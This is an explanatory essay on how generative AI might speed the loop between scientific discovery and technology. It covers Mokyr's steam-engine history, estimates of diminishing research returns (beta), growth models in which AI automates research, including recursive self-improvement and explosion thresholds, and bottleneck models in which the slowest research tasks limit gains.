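# How generative AI could change the loop between discovery and new technology

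## The innovation loop and the places where AI can enter it

The innovation loop is the cycle in which knowledge leads to new technology, and technology provides the money, instruments and questions that lead to more knowledge. Until recently, machines helped people see, measure and calculate, but people chose the questions and came up with the answers. Generative AI (systems that produce text, code, designs or proofs, including agents that carry out long tasks with software tools) can now do some of that work. How much this matters depends on which parts of the loop AI takes over and how quickly progress gets harder as it accumulates. Economists were measuring the second factor long before generative AI existed.

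### Once round the loop with the steam engine

Somebody first has to choose a question. In the early seventeenth century, pump makers knew that a suction pump would not raise water more than about ten metres, but they could not explain why. The Italian physicist Evangelista Torricelli proposed that the air pressing on the water in the well has weight, and that this weight pushes the water up the pipe until the column is as heavy as the air can support. He could test this with mercury, which is nearly fourteen times as dense as water and so should rise only about a fourteenth as high. In 1643 Torricelli and his colleague Vincenzo Viviani tried it, and the mercury stood at about 76 centimetres.

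Turning the answer into a working technology took much longer. Around 1650 Otto von Guericke, in Magdeburg, built the first vacuum pump and showed how hard the atmosphere presses on an emptied vessel. Denis Papin, a French physicist, realized that steam could also empty a cylinder. When the steam filling the cylinder cools, it condenses into a little water and leaves a near-vacuum, and the atmosphere pushes a piston into it. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, used an engine based on this principle to pump water out of a coal mine.

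Fuel use and metalworking then limited the engine's spread. Newcomen's engines burned so much coal that they were economical mainly at coal mines. James Watt, an instrument maker in Glasgow, patented a design that used much less coal in 1769, but he could not build it well until the ironmaster John Wilkinson found a way to bore cylinders accurately in the 1770s. Accurate boring was for some years a bottleneck, a task that limits the whole process however fast the other tasks become. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged customers a share of their savings on coal, which paid for more engineering.

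The last step brought a new question. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work any engine could get, at most, out of a given amount of heat. People had little reason to ask this before engines existed. Carnot's answer became a foundation of thermodynamics. One turn of the loop, from Torricelli's mercury to Carnot, took 181 years.

### Knowing why and knowing how

In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2025) used the chain from Torricelli to the steam engine as an example of a positive feedback loop between science and technology. He divides useful ideas into propositional knowledge (why things work) and prescriptive knowledge (how to make them work). Science drives technology, and technology supplies science with instruments. He thinks this loop need not settle down.

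For most of history, knowing how to make something had little to do with knowing why it worked. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the Nobel Prize's account for general readers, notes that Britain and Sweden acquired heavy ploughs, windmills and the printing press between 1300 and 1700 while income per person hardly changed. Craftsmen had recipes but didn't know why they worked, so they could not tell a promising line of work from a hopeless one such as alchemy. Tinkering could still produce useful inventions. A writer at Econlib, an economics site, gives the example of the spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves developed without relying on any scientific principle. But a recipe is hard to extend when nobody knows why it works, and it can be hard to persuade others to use it. In the nineteenth century, the Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died when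 doctors washed their hands. He could not explain why, and the Nobel account suggests that his ideas might have caught on sooner if he could have.

Once the two kinds of knowledge connected, both got better. Steelmakers improved their methods when they understood that oxygen removes carbon from molten iron. New tools also advanced science. Mokyr cites Joseph Jackson Lister's microscope lens of 1830, which removed the blur and false colour that had kept earlier users from seeing bacteria clearly, and X-ray crystallography, which contributed to more than 20 Nobel Prizes and helped reveal the structure of DNA. The published text of the lecture, excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable?* (2026), adds the laser, which physicists used to confirm the existence of gravitational waves and other scientists use to analyse proteins and Martian rocks.

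Mokyr is more optimistic than pessimists such as the economist Robert Gordon, who hold that inventors have already picked the low-hanging fruit. He answers that science keeps building taller ladders, and he worries more about politics than about running out of ideas. His history supports the claim that the loop exists and that instruments drive it. It provides little evidence about the loop's speed, because he chose successful instruments with hindsight, and these cannot show whether each advance takes more effort than the one before.

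### The price of the next idea

Economists put that cost into an ideas production function, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from the research effort people put in and the stock of ideas they already have:

new ideas per year = constant × research effort × (stock of ideas)^(1 − beta)

Nobody can count the stock of ideas directly. For a whole economy, researchers infer it from total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Dividing both sides by the stock gives the growth rate:

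growth rate of ideas = constant × research effort ÷ (stock of ideas)^beta

Beta measures diminishing returns to research. If beta is zero, the stock drops out of the second equation, and a fixed number of researchers keeps up the same percentage growth forever. If beta is above zero, the growth rate from the same number of researchers falls every year. If beta is above one, even the absolute amount that each researcher adds falls. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2021) adds an exponent on research effort, because twice as many researchers may partly duplicate each other's work. The version here sets that exponent to one. According to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, economists have applied the same equation to single technologies such as computer hardware and farm crops.

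In this equation, the growth rate stays constant only if research effort grows as fast as the denominator, which grows beta times as fast as the stock of ideas.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated how much research effort growth requires. They divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers, then compared that number with the growth it produced. Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

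Chips have one of the lowest estimated betas, about 0.2, because beta compares research effort with progress, and chips made a great deal of progress. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort doubled a little over four times while chip density doubled more than twenty times, a ratio of roughly one fifth. For corn and soybeans, beta is around 6 or 7.

Bloom and colleagues estimate beta at about 3.1 for the US economy as a whole. To keep productivity growing at 1% a year, research effort must then grow about 3.1% a year, doubling roughly every 22 years. By the time productivity has doubled, research effort must have grown eight- or ninefold.

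The exact figure depends on how research spending is adjusted for wages. In their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), Bloom and colleagues used other wage series and got 2.5 and 2.6, which would mean that effort needs to double every 27 or 28 years. The direction of the overall result stays the same, although one of their two measures for cotton shows research becoming more productive. The trend is similar for new drugs. According to CEIBS's *Will AI drive the next wave of innovation—or stall it?*, a business school's write-up of a speech by Mokyr, the inflation-adjusted cost of a newly approved US drug has doubled about every nine years since 1950.

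Research employment in the United States grew 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018, according to Jones. At a beta of 3.1, growth of 2.1% supports productivity growth of only about 0.7%. But ideas cross borders, and by his figures research employment in the United States, other rich countries, China and Russia combined grew 3.0% a year in the later period, about enough for 1% productivity growth. He is unsure how to count Chinese research, some of which may be catching up with existing technology.

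*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) seriously challenges this reading. It follows the patents of all US firms over 45 years and finds that patents per unit of research spending have risen. It also finds that a firm's patent growth predicts its labour productivity growth about as well as it ever did, which counts against the objection that firms now patent smaller steps. The growth that firms get apart from their patents has fallen.

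The two results can both be right. Bloom and colleagues estimate beta for the economy directly from research spending and growth, so any obstacle between an idea and its spread through the economy shows up in their figure as ideas getting harder to find. The difference matters in practice for AI. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG) think tank, argues that large numbers of artificial researchers are just what growth needs if research yields are the constraint, but may not be if the constraint is elsewhere. The US evidence does not yet settle which is the case, and a beta of 3.1 is best read as reflecting the difficulty of the whole process from research to growth.

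### AI as a method of invention

Lenses, pumps and lasers also entered the loop, so AI needs some further property to count as a new kind of thing. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019; working paper 2018) made an early argument that it has one. Its central phrase, the "invention of a method of inventing", comes from the economist Zvi Griliches, who studied hybrid corn in the 1950s. He used it to describe double-cross hybridization, a procedure with which breeders could make a suitable variety for each locality. The procedure also led breeders, who had concentrated on better self-fertilization, to turn largely to crossing.

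Most research tools only make an existing process cheaper or better. A few change how research is done, but only in one field. The OncoMouse, a genetically engineered laboratory mouse, reshaped biomedical research but has no obvious use in aerospace. Cockburn and colleagues argued that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large data sets, both changes how research is done and applies in almost every field. They saw digital computing as the closest precedent.

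Their evidence was weaker than their argument. They counted papers and patents from 1990 to 2015 and found that papers on machine learning shifted sharply towards applications after 2009. This shows that researchers adopted the tool, but not that they discovered more with it. Atomwise, the start-up they opened with, used neural networks to predict which molecules might make drugs, but they noted that such methods had not yet brought a new drug to market.

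The systems they had in mind classified and predicted, while a person still framed the problem. A generative system that drafts a proof, or writes and runs the code for an experiment, also proposes and tests answers, so it covers more of the loop than they had reason to consider.

### Tool, researcher, and object of research

AI can act on the loop in three roles, and the equation treats them differently.

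As a tool, AI makes each human researcher more productive. Mokyr calls it a fabulous research assistant. His examples include GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that identified 2.2 million new crystal structures. These are candidates, and somebody still has to make and test the useful ones. In the equation, a tool that doubles every researcher's output works like a single doubling of research effort. With a beta of 3 and normal growth of 1% a year, growth jumps to 2%, and half of the extra growth is gone after about 14 years, by Jones's calculation. Productivity ends up roughly 26% higher than it would have been, and growth returns to 1%. That would be a large one-time gain, but the tools would have to keep improving for growth to stay above its old rate.

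As a researcher, AI adds to the research effort. The supply of human researchers depends on population, schooling and the share of people who go into research. Jones estimates that once schooling and that share stop rising, US income per person would grow about 0.3% a year in the long run, against 2% historically. If the population shrinks and the number of researchers shrinks with it, the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling and living standards stop rising. The share could still rise, since only one or two people in every thousand worldwide work in research. But software that can do research does not have to be raised and educated, and people can run as many copies as they have computers for. Chip density doubled every two years for four decades, while human research effort would have to double every 22 years just to keep growth at 1%. Because computing has grown so much faster than that,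 some economists take seriously the possibility of explosive growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

AI is also a technology that people are trying to improve. When AI systems help develop their own more capable successors, which then help develop the next ones, the process is called recursive self-improvement. In the equation, the stock of ideas about AI then feeds directly into research effort. How far this process can go depends on the beta of AI research. The economy-wide beta may be a poor estimate of it, because beta varies widely between fields: it is 0.2 for chips and near 7 for corn.

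The roles overlap in practice. An engineer at an AI company may use a model to tidy code in the morning and leave it to run experiments on its successor overnight. Still, evidence about one role does not easily apply to another. A trial in which scientists write faster with a chatbot is evidence about AI as a tool, but we can learn little from it about AI that works on its own.

### Pace and direction

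So far the argument has been about pace. The equation has a single stock of ideas, so a year of work on malaria and a year of work on advertising differ only in how much they add to it. Economists of innovation treat the direction of research, meaning which problems people work on, as a separate issue that can go wrong even when there is enough research overall.

New instruments have long influenced what scientists choose to study. Lenses drew them towards the very small and the very distant, and the steam engine drew physicists towards heat. Cockburn and colleagues expected deep learning to draw researchers away from routine, labour-intensive work and towards problems with large data sets for training. They also expected companies to compete to control those data sets and keep them private. A field with little data, or whose data only a few organisations control, could then lose researchers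 for reasons unrelated to its importance.

The direction of research also affects its pace. If AI moves effort from fields where ideas are hard to find to fields where they are easy to find, measured progress speeds up, at least until the easy fields get harder. Whether people are better off depends on what researchers would have found in the neglected fields, which total factor productivity doesn't measure.

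## Growth models in which AI does the research

For most of history, better technology produced more researchers because it fed more people. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years, the human population grew faster the larger it was. This is consistent with a loop in which more people have more ideas and better ideas feed more people. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites Kremer's result as a case of hyperbolic growth, one form of explosive growth. The loop has since weakened because richer families have fewer children. Higher output still pays for schools and laboratories, but it no longer leads to more people.

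If AI running on computers can do research, more output buys more computers, which increase research effort. That effort produces more ideas, which raise output again. Whether growth becomes explosive depends on whether research effort grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, which beta measures.

### One technology that works on itself

Take a single technology whose research effort grows in step with its own level. AI software comes close to this. If somebody makes a model run twice as efficiently, the same computers can run twice as many copies of it, and if those copies do the research, research effort has doubled too. Effort in the ideas production function is then proportional to the stock of ideas, and the growth rate becomes:

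growth rate of ideas = constant × (stock of ideas)^(1 − beta)

Each doubling of the stock multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − beta), so each doubling takes 2^(beta − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes 2^(beta − 1) years.

| Beta | Length of successive doublings, in years | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35, 0.25 … | 3.3 years |
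| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 … | 10 years |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 … | 1,023 years |

With a beta of 0.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 3.4 years. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. The claim is that the curve might fit well for many doublings before some limit takes over. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite.

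When AI does the research, growth slows only if beta is above one, whereas with a fixed number of human researchers it slows whenever beta is above zero. An economist can therefore accept that ideas are getting harder to find and still take explosive growth seriously. The threshold is lower if researchers get in each other's way. If doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by only half, growth accelerates only when beta is below about 0.58.

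The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a version of this example in 1985. He supposed that AI supplied all the labour behind Moore's Law, so that each doubling of computer speed also doubled the speed of the researchers working on the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes half a year, and infinitely many doublings take four years in total. Each doubling is no harder than the last, so beta is zero. With the beta of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for chips, the total would be about 4.7 years.

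### Machines bought out of output

Solomonoff's example leaves out the economy, including the cost of the computers. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) puts the same loop into a standard growth model, and most later work by economists starts from that model. The paper tests the British mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

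In one growth model, research is a bundle of tasks, such as running experiments, sequencing genomes or solving equations. People do each task until a machine can. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Effective research effort and the economy then grow steadily, though not explosively. Without this automation, growth would come to a halt if the population stayed constant.

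Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. This happens if machines do all the work of producing goods while technology keeps improving, because machines then help build more machines at an ever faster rate. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, as in the first row of the table. This can happen if machines do all the research.

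It can also happen when machines do only part of it. In the version where this is possible, growth is explosive if:

research automation share ÷ (labour share × beta) > 1

The labour share is the fraction of output that goes to workers, about two thirds in rich countries. It appears because a 1% rise in productivity raises output by more than 1%. Firms invest part of the extra output in machines, which raises output again, and with a labour share of two thirds the total comes to 1.5%. If half of all tasks in both production and research are automatic, and beta is 0.5, the left side is 2 and growth explodes. (The printed proof contained a mistake. The economist Philip Trammell supplied a correct one, and the result stands.)

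The economy-wide beta of 3.1 leads to a very different conclusion. Even if machines did every research task, the left side would be only 1 ÷ (0.67 × 3.1), or 0.48, so long-run growth would roughly double and then stay at its new rate. *Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, uses a simpler condition, that the automation share must reach beta, and also concludes that an explosion is unlikely. Reviewing this literature, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions, while automating research might not do so by itself. The formula explains why, since automating production pushes the labour share towards zero, which makes the left side very large whatever beta is.

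### Software, chips and everything else

The figure of 0.48 depends on treating all research as one activity with one beta. AI systems that do research run on software and chips, and progress in both has taken much less research effort than progress in the economy at large. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits research into linked sectors, so that a discovery in one can raise the productivity of research in the others. One of its four authors, Anton Korinek, did this research at the University of Virginia and has since joined the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic.

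In the model, the amount of AI labour depends on how many chips the economy has bought, how good the chips are and how efficiently the software uses them. Two kinds of feedback raise it. In the technological feedback, AI workers do research that improves software and chips, which is equivalent to having more AI workers. In the economic feedback, AI workers raise output, and firms and investors spend some of it on more chips. The economic feedback is slower, but it can also work within a single firm whose better models earn revenue to fund the next ones.

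The explosion condition adds up these effects. Suppose AI labour grows by 1% a year. If that growth, working through every sector, leads to more than 1% a year of further growth in AI labour, the process feeds itself and speeds up. With the exponent on research effort set to one, as before, there are four terms:

| Where AI does the work | Term | Beta | Value if AI does all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
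| Software research | automation share ÷ beta | 1 | 1 |
| Hardware research | automation share ÷ beta | 0.2 | 5 |
| All other research | automation share ÷ (labour share × beta) | 3.1 | 0.48 |
| Production of goods and services | automation share | – | 1 |

Growth is explosive if the four terms add up to more than 1.

In the software term, if AI does 30% of the tasks in software research, then 1% more AI labour means 0.3% more research effort. Research effort that grows 0.3% a year can sustain software progress of 0.3% divided by beta. Better software counts directly as more AI labour, so this result is added directly to the sum. The hardware term has the same form, but a beta of 0.2 multiplies the effect by five. In the term for all other research, which comes from Aghion and colleagues, research raises productivity, which raises output, which pays for chips. Production has no beta because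 AI workers there add to output but yield no ideas.

If AI does the same share of the tasks in every sector, the sum is about 7.5 times that share, so it passes 1 when the share reaches 13%. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues call this threshold, the model's best-known result, surprisingly low in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers. If AI works only on software and hardware research, the multiplier is 6 and the threshold is 17%. With hardware research alone, they are 5 and 20%. With software research alone, the sum never passes 1. Even if AI does all of that research, the sum only reaches the boundary between steady and accelerating growth, as in the middle row of the doubling table.

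Hardware research therefore contributes two thirds of the total. Automating a given share of hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating the same share of general research, which is the kind most people picture when they imagine AI making discoveries.

Growth also rises well before the threshold. Davidson and colleagues find that it doubles when AI does 8% of tasks. The sum is then about 0.6, so every 1% of extra AI labour leads to another 0.6%, which leads to another 0.36%, and so on until the original 1% has become 2.5%. The closer the sum gets to 1, the longer this chain continues, so raising AI's share of tasks from 8% to 13% is enough to make growth explosive.

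### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues also simulated a case in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else, and the model's output becomes infinite within six years. Full automation of software research contributes 1 to the sum, which is right at the threshold for this result. Automating 5% of hardware research adds 0.25, which is enough to cross it. Production adds another 0.05 and other research about 0.02, for a total of 1.32.

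The speed comes from the starting point, which Davidson and colleagues set to match recent trends in AI. These trends are extremely fast by the standards of other technologies. The computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, and the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. An economy that began with the same sum but ordinary rates of progress would take far longer.

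They call the calculation illustrative and back-of-the-envelope. It assumes that AI does every software research task, including choosing what to try, and it leaves out bottlenecks. According to their paper, bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough, but this adds an assumption about the pace of automation, which nobody has measured.

### How much depends on the betas

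The software beta of 1 is based on little data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates it much as Bloom and colleagues did for chips, by comparing the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency. Both have roughly tripled each year, so beta is about 1.

Other estimates of software progress lead to different conclusions. Cunningham and colleagues list studies that estimate growth of 1.5 times a year for small models, 2.5 times for the largest ones, 3.5 times when every stage of development is counted, and 10 times in the most recent estimate. If effort has tripled each year, these figures imply betas of about 2.7, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5. The studies measure different parts of the process, so error does not explain all of the spread. Still, the betas cover nearly the whole range of the doubling table, from rapid slowdown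 to a singularity within a few years, so the evidence supports almost any answer to whether software research could take off by itself.

Effort is also hard to measure, because AI companies don't publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and the computing power that AI agents use. Spending on agents used to be small, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that agents' share of research computing had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, software progress would have to speed up as well for beta to stay at 1.

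The 13% threshold depends little on the software beta or the economy-wide beta. It stays between about 12% and 15% for any software beta from 0.5 to 2.7, and halving the economy-wide beta lowers it by about one percentage point. The dispute over whether ideas are getting harder to find across the economy therefore hardly matters for this result. The hardware beta matters more, since doubling it from 0.2 to 0.4 would raise the threshold to 20%.

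Applying the hardware figure to the future assumes that the research effort needed for further progress in chips will rise as slowly as it did between 1971 and 2014. Ord points out that chips will eventually reach physical limits, and that manufacturers need time to start producing a new generation, especially when it requires a new manufacturing method.

All the betas describe human researchers, and the same values may not apply to AI. Aghion and colleagues give two reasons why ideas might get harder to find. People have to learn more and more before they can add anything new, and the easier discoveries may already be gone. An AI system that can take in far more of the existing literature than any person might escape the first problem but not the second. AI's beta could therefore be lower than the historical one, which would make an explosion easier than the calibration suggests, but nobody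 knows how much of the measured beta comes from each problem.

Cunningham and colleagues prefer to measure the loop as a whole, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' scores on many benchmarks. By their figures, raising the index by one point takes about a 15% increase in software efficiency. With a beta of 1, each point must raise the productivity of AI research by 15% for the loop to sustain itself. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point and think it is rising.

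### What one elasticity does

Davidson and colleagues assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, as Aghion and colleagues do in their example of partial automation. This means that 1% more AI labour raises output by the same percentage however much AI labour there already is. If AI does 13% of the tasks and people do the rest, a millionfold increase in AI labour raises output about sixfold when human labour stays the same.

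A threshold at partial automation, such as 13% of tasks, exists only under the convenient assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one. Aghion and colleagues show that if the elasticity is below one, AI has to do every task before growth can explode, because whatever people still do holds back the rest. If it is above one, machines can replace researchers so easily that ordinary investment is enough for an explosion, without further automation.

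Most economists who work on this think the true value is below one. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, calls the resulting bottlenecks "weak links", and notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s without being 100 million times more productive. Davidson and colleagues agree that these bottlenecks matter, but argue that AI may keep taking over new tasks fast enough to make up for them. In that case, automation has to continue beyond the 13%.

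Within each task that AI does, the standard model lets quantity replace quality without limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT papers. Because that is hard to believe, the paper separates two kinds of progress that the standard model merges. Efficiency is how much research AI gets done per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do. Raising efficiency is like adding more students, which doesn't enable AI to do tasks that need a researcher like Radford.

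Ord agrees that the standard model describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, but he draws the opposite lesson. AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so if that were more productive, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound. Both arguments are reasonable. Which one matters more depends on how the range of tasks AI can do grows as its software improves, which the betas don't measure.

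Fast progress in AI research could also remain confined to that field. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones, which raise output in the rest of the economy. Optimising code is easy to check, and AI may get very good at it without getting equally good at work where success is harder to judge. Software efficiency could then accelerate for years with little change in economic growth. Most of the economic feedback would also be missing, because extra spending on chips would depend on investors' expectations.

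### A condition without a date

The explosion condition determines whether growth will accelerate, but not how soon. In the single-technology example, a beta of 0.95 is enough for a singularity, but each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, so reaching the singularity takes 29 times as long as the first doubling. If the first takes a year, that is 29 years. If it takes 20 years, which is closer to the pace of a fast-growing national economy, it is almost six centuries. Output may take many decades to diverge when the sum is only just above 1, as Davidson and colleagues note, so an economy could cross the threshold without anyone noticing for a generation.

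Dates from these models also tend to be too early, because the equations let every improvement feed back instantly. An AI system actually has to design and train its successor before the successor can begin work. Ord calls the time one round of this loop takes the generation time. If it has a minimum, however short, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because each round can multiply capability by more than the one before, but capability never becomes infinite at a finite date. A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. This happens if each round takes half as long as the last, but not if the tenth round takes a tenth as long as the first, the hundredth a hundredth, and so on.

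Even if delays in the research loop prevent a singularity, change could still be very fast. A process that doubles capability in its first year, quadruples it in its second and multiplies it by sixteen in its third would overwhelm most institutions without ever approaching a singularity. But delays do weaken the exact predictions. Training runs take weeks or months and new chip factories take years, so a result like "within six years" partly reflects the assumption that the loop has no delays.

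### Whether ideas get harder to find at all

All of these models are semi-endogenous, which means that beta is above zero. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell thinks that people who study AI rely too heavily on this approach, partly because its main proponent, Charles Jones, happens to be interested in AI, and several researchers who write about AI and growth, including Trammell by his own account, happen to find it convincing.

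The main rival school explains the same history with models in which a fixed number of researchers can keep improving any one product at a steady percentage rate forever. As the population grows, firms develop more products, so the research effort per product stays about the same. More researchers therefore bring more variety but not faster growth. Bloom and colleagues showed that particular products need ever more research, but Trammell argues that this does not rule out the rival explanation. When a product becomes hard to improve, firms may replace it with a new one that still has room for improvement.

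Trammell also found a problem with the rival models. If spreading research over fewer products makes each one improve faster, a country could get almost unlimited growth by giving up most of its products and concentrating on the rest. Nearly all the models in the school imply this, yet it seems absurd that no country or company would have tried it. Trammell sees two possible explanations. The one Trammell finds much less plausible is that firms really have wasted enormous effort, because each needs its own product to protect and profit from. In that case, automated researchers who could coordinate better would speed up growth sharply even if they were no more numerous than human ones.

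Adding researchers to the same product at the same time may soon stop helping. No team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. If this limit holds, even millions of AI researchers would add little to the rate at which any product improves. Full automation would still make growth accelerate, because robots could build more robots and get steadily better at it, but the growth rate would rise at a limited pace, without a singularity.

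Klüppel and Knott, cited in the OECD.AI article, argue that Bloom and colleagues mismeasured research productivity. Their own estimates put beta slightly below zero, which means ideas are getting a little easier to find. But they also find that more research effort leads to slightly fewer new ideas. Taken literally, doubling the number of researchers would cut the flow of new ideas by about 7%, and adding many AI researchers would also reduce it. Klüppel and Knott attribute this to the way firms organise research, so their estimate is a poor guide to what AI would do in a laboratory organised differently.

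Trammell's best guess is that rising difficulty explains most of the long decline in what each researcher achieves. Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, has suggested that red tape and changes in culture have also made researchers less productive. If Collison is even partly right, some of the measured beta reflects institutions rather than rising difficulty, and the same permits and approvals would also slow down AI researchers that need them.

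## Models in which the slowest research tasks set the pace

An AI system that needs a permit has to wait for it as long as a person would, however fast it does the rest of its work. Such delays matter little if more of one kind of work can make up for less of another, but a great deal if tasks are complementary, meaning that a project needs all of them. The 13% threshold assumes an elasticity of substitution of one, which is the borderline between the two cases. Economists who assume stronger complementarity predict much less acceleration from the same improvements in AI.

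### Two tasks, two averages

Suppose a laboratory spends half its time on analysis and half on experiments, and AI makes the analysis 100 times as fast. If either task could stand in for the other, the laboratory's new pace would be the arithmetic mean of the two speeds, (100 + 1) ÷ 2, or about 50 times the old pace. If every result needs both tasks, the new pace is the harmonic mean, 2 ÷ (1/100 + 1/1), or 1.98 times the old pace. The work takes about half as long as before because analysis takes almost no time but experiments are no faster. Even infinitely fast analysis would only double the original pace.

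*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) uses a number called theta to choose between these averages. Theta is 1 for the arithmetic mean, 0 for the geometric mean and −1 for the harmonic mean. The geometric mean is 10 in this example and can still grow without limit. As theta falls towards minus infinity, the average approaches the speed of the slowest task. The elasticity of substitution equals 1 ÷ (1 − theta), so it is 0.5 for the harmonic mean.

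### How much a perfect machine would help

Benjamin Jones, who wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, asks how much more progress a laboratory could make on the same budget if AI improved. In his model, people can do every research task, and machines, including AI, microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators, can do some of them. The laboratory uses a machine for a task only when that is cheaper than paying a person, and it divides its budget to make as much progress as possible. The gain from better AI depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and theta.

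Wages take about two thirds of research spending in rich countries, so Jones starts with machines taking the other third. With theta at −1, he then makes the machines infinitely good at the tasks they already do. Those tasks made up a third of the constraint on progress, so removing that third makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The money that paid for those tasks moves to the remaining ones and speeds them up 1.5 times as well, so progress becomes 2.25 times as fast overall.

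Most of that gain comes early. By his formula, machines that are twice as good raise the pace by 23%, machines ten times as good raise it by 68%, and machines a hundred times as good roughly double it. Even a 2.25-fold increase is a generous estimate, because much non-wage spending goes to buildings, materials and instruments that software cannot replace. If AI covers only half of the machine tasks, five sixths of the original spending still goes to other things, and infinitely capable AI multiplies the pace by only 1.44 (1.2 × 1.2).

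To get past these limits, AI has to take over work that people do. The largest possible gain is:

(1 ÷ share of original spending on tasks AI does not do)^(1 − 1/theta)

With theta at −1 the exponent is 2. If infinitely capable AI does all the machine tasks and a quarter of the human ones, the share left over is three quarters of two thirds, which is one half, so the pace can rise at most 4 times. If AI takes over 90% of the human tasks, the share left is one fifteenth and the limit is 225 times. The limits look quite different at other values of theta:

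| Human tasks AI takes over | Theta −2.3 (elasticity 0.3) | Theta −1 (elasticity 0.5) | Theta −0.5 (elasticity 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| 25% | 2.7 | 4 | 8 |
| 50% | 4.8 | 9 | 27 |
| 90% | 48 | 225 | 3,375 |

Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds progress up tenfold, roughly what the Industrial Revolution did to economic growth. With theta at −1, AI has to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks before a tenfold gain is possible. If it takes over 60% of them, it also has to be about 100 times as productive as today's research machines, and at 80% about ten times. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at many times human speed. If more than half of research tasks cannot be done on a computer, then in this model such a system would not speed progress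 up tenfold.

Automating more research tasks doesn't help much if the machines are poor value. In one of Jones's cases, machines do half of all research tasks for a third of the spending, so they are cheaper than people. If machines with the same cost advantage did every task, research would be 2.25 times as fast. If machines cost as much per task as people, full automation would bring no gain.

All these multiples are immediate gains, and when beta is above zero, the boost to growth from any single improvement fades. But a gain far below tenfold would still change a great deal if successive improvements sustained it. Over 150 years, productivity growth of 1.8% a year multiplies living standards by about 15, while growth of 2.6%, which is 1.44 times as fast, multiplies them by almost 50.

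### Evidence that theta is near −1

The most direct evidence comes from Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2019), who fitted an equation of this form to scientific papers and patents. They used differences between collaborators to estimate theta for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Their estimates were below zero in every field, with a median of about −1. But they measured how well one researcher's strength makes up for another's weakness, which may differ from how well abundant machine analysis makes up for scarce experiments.

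Other arguments also support a low theta. In computing, Amdahl's Law gives the speed of a whole system as the weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts, which corresponds to a theta of exactly −1. If one serious mistake can ruin a project, theta must be zero or below, because only then does a task with no useful output bring the total to zero. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed.

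Benjamin Jones also notes that economists, himself included, rely on regression analysis. Inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime. His computer does it in a minute, yet economists do not understand the economy millions of times better. Charles Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that this is because somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

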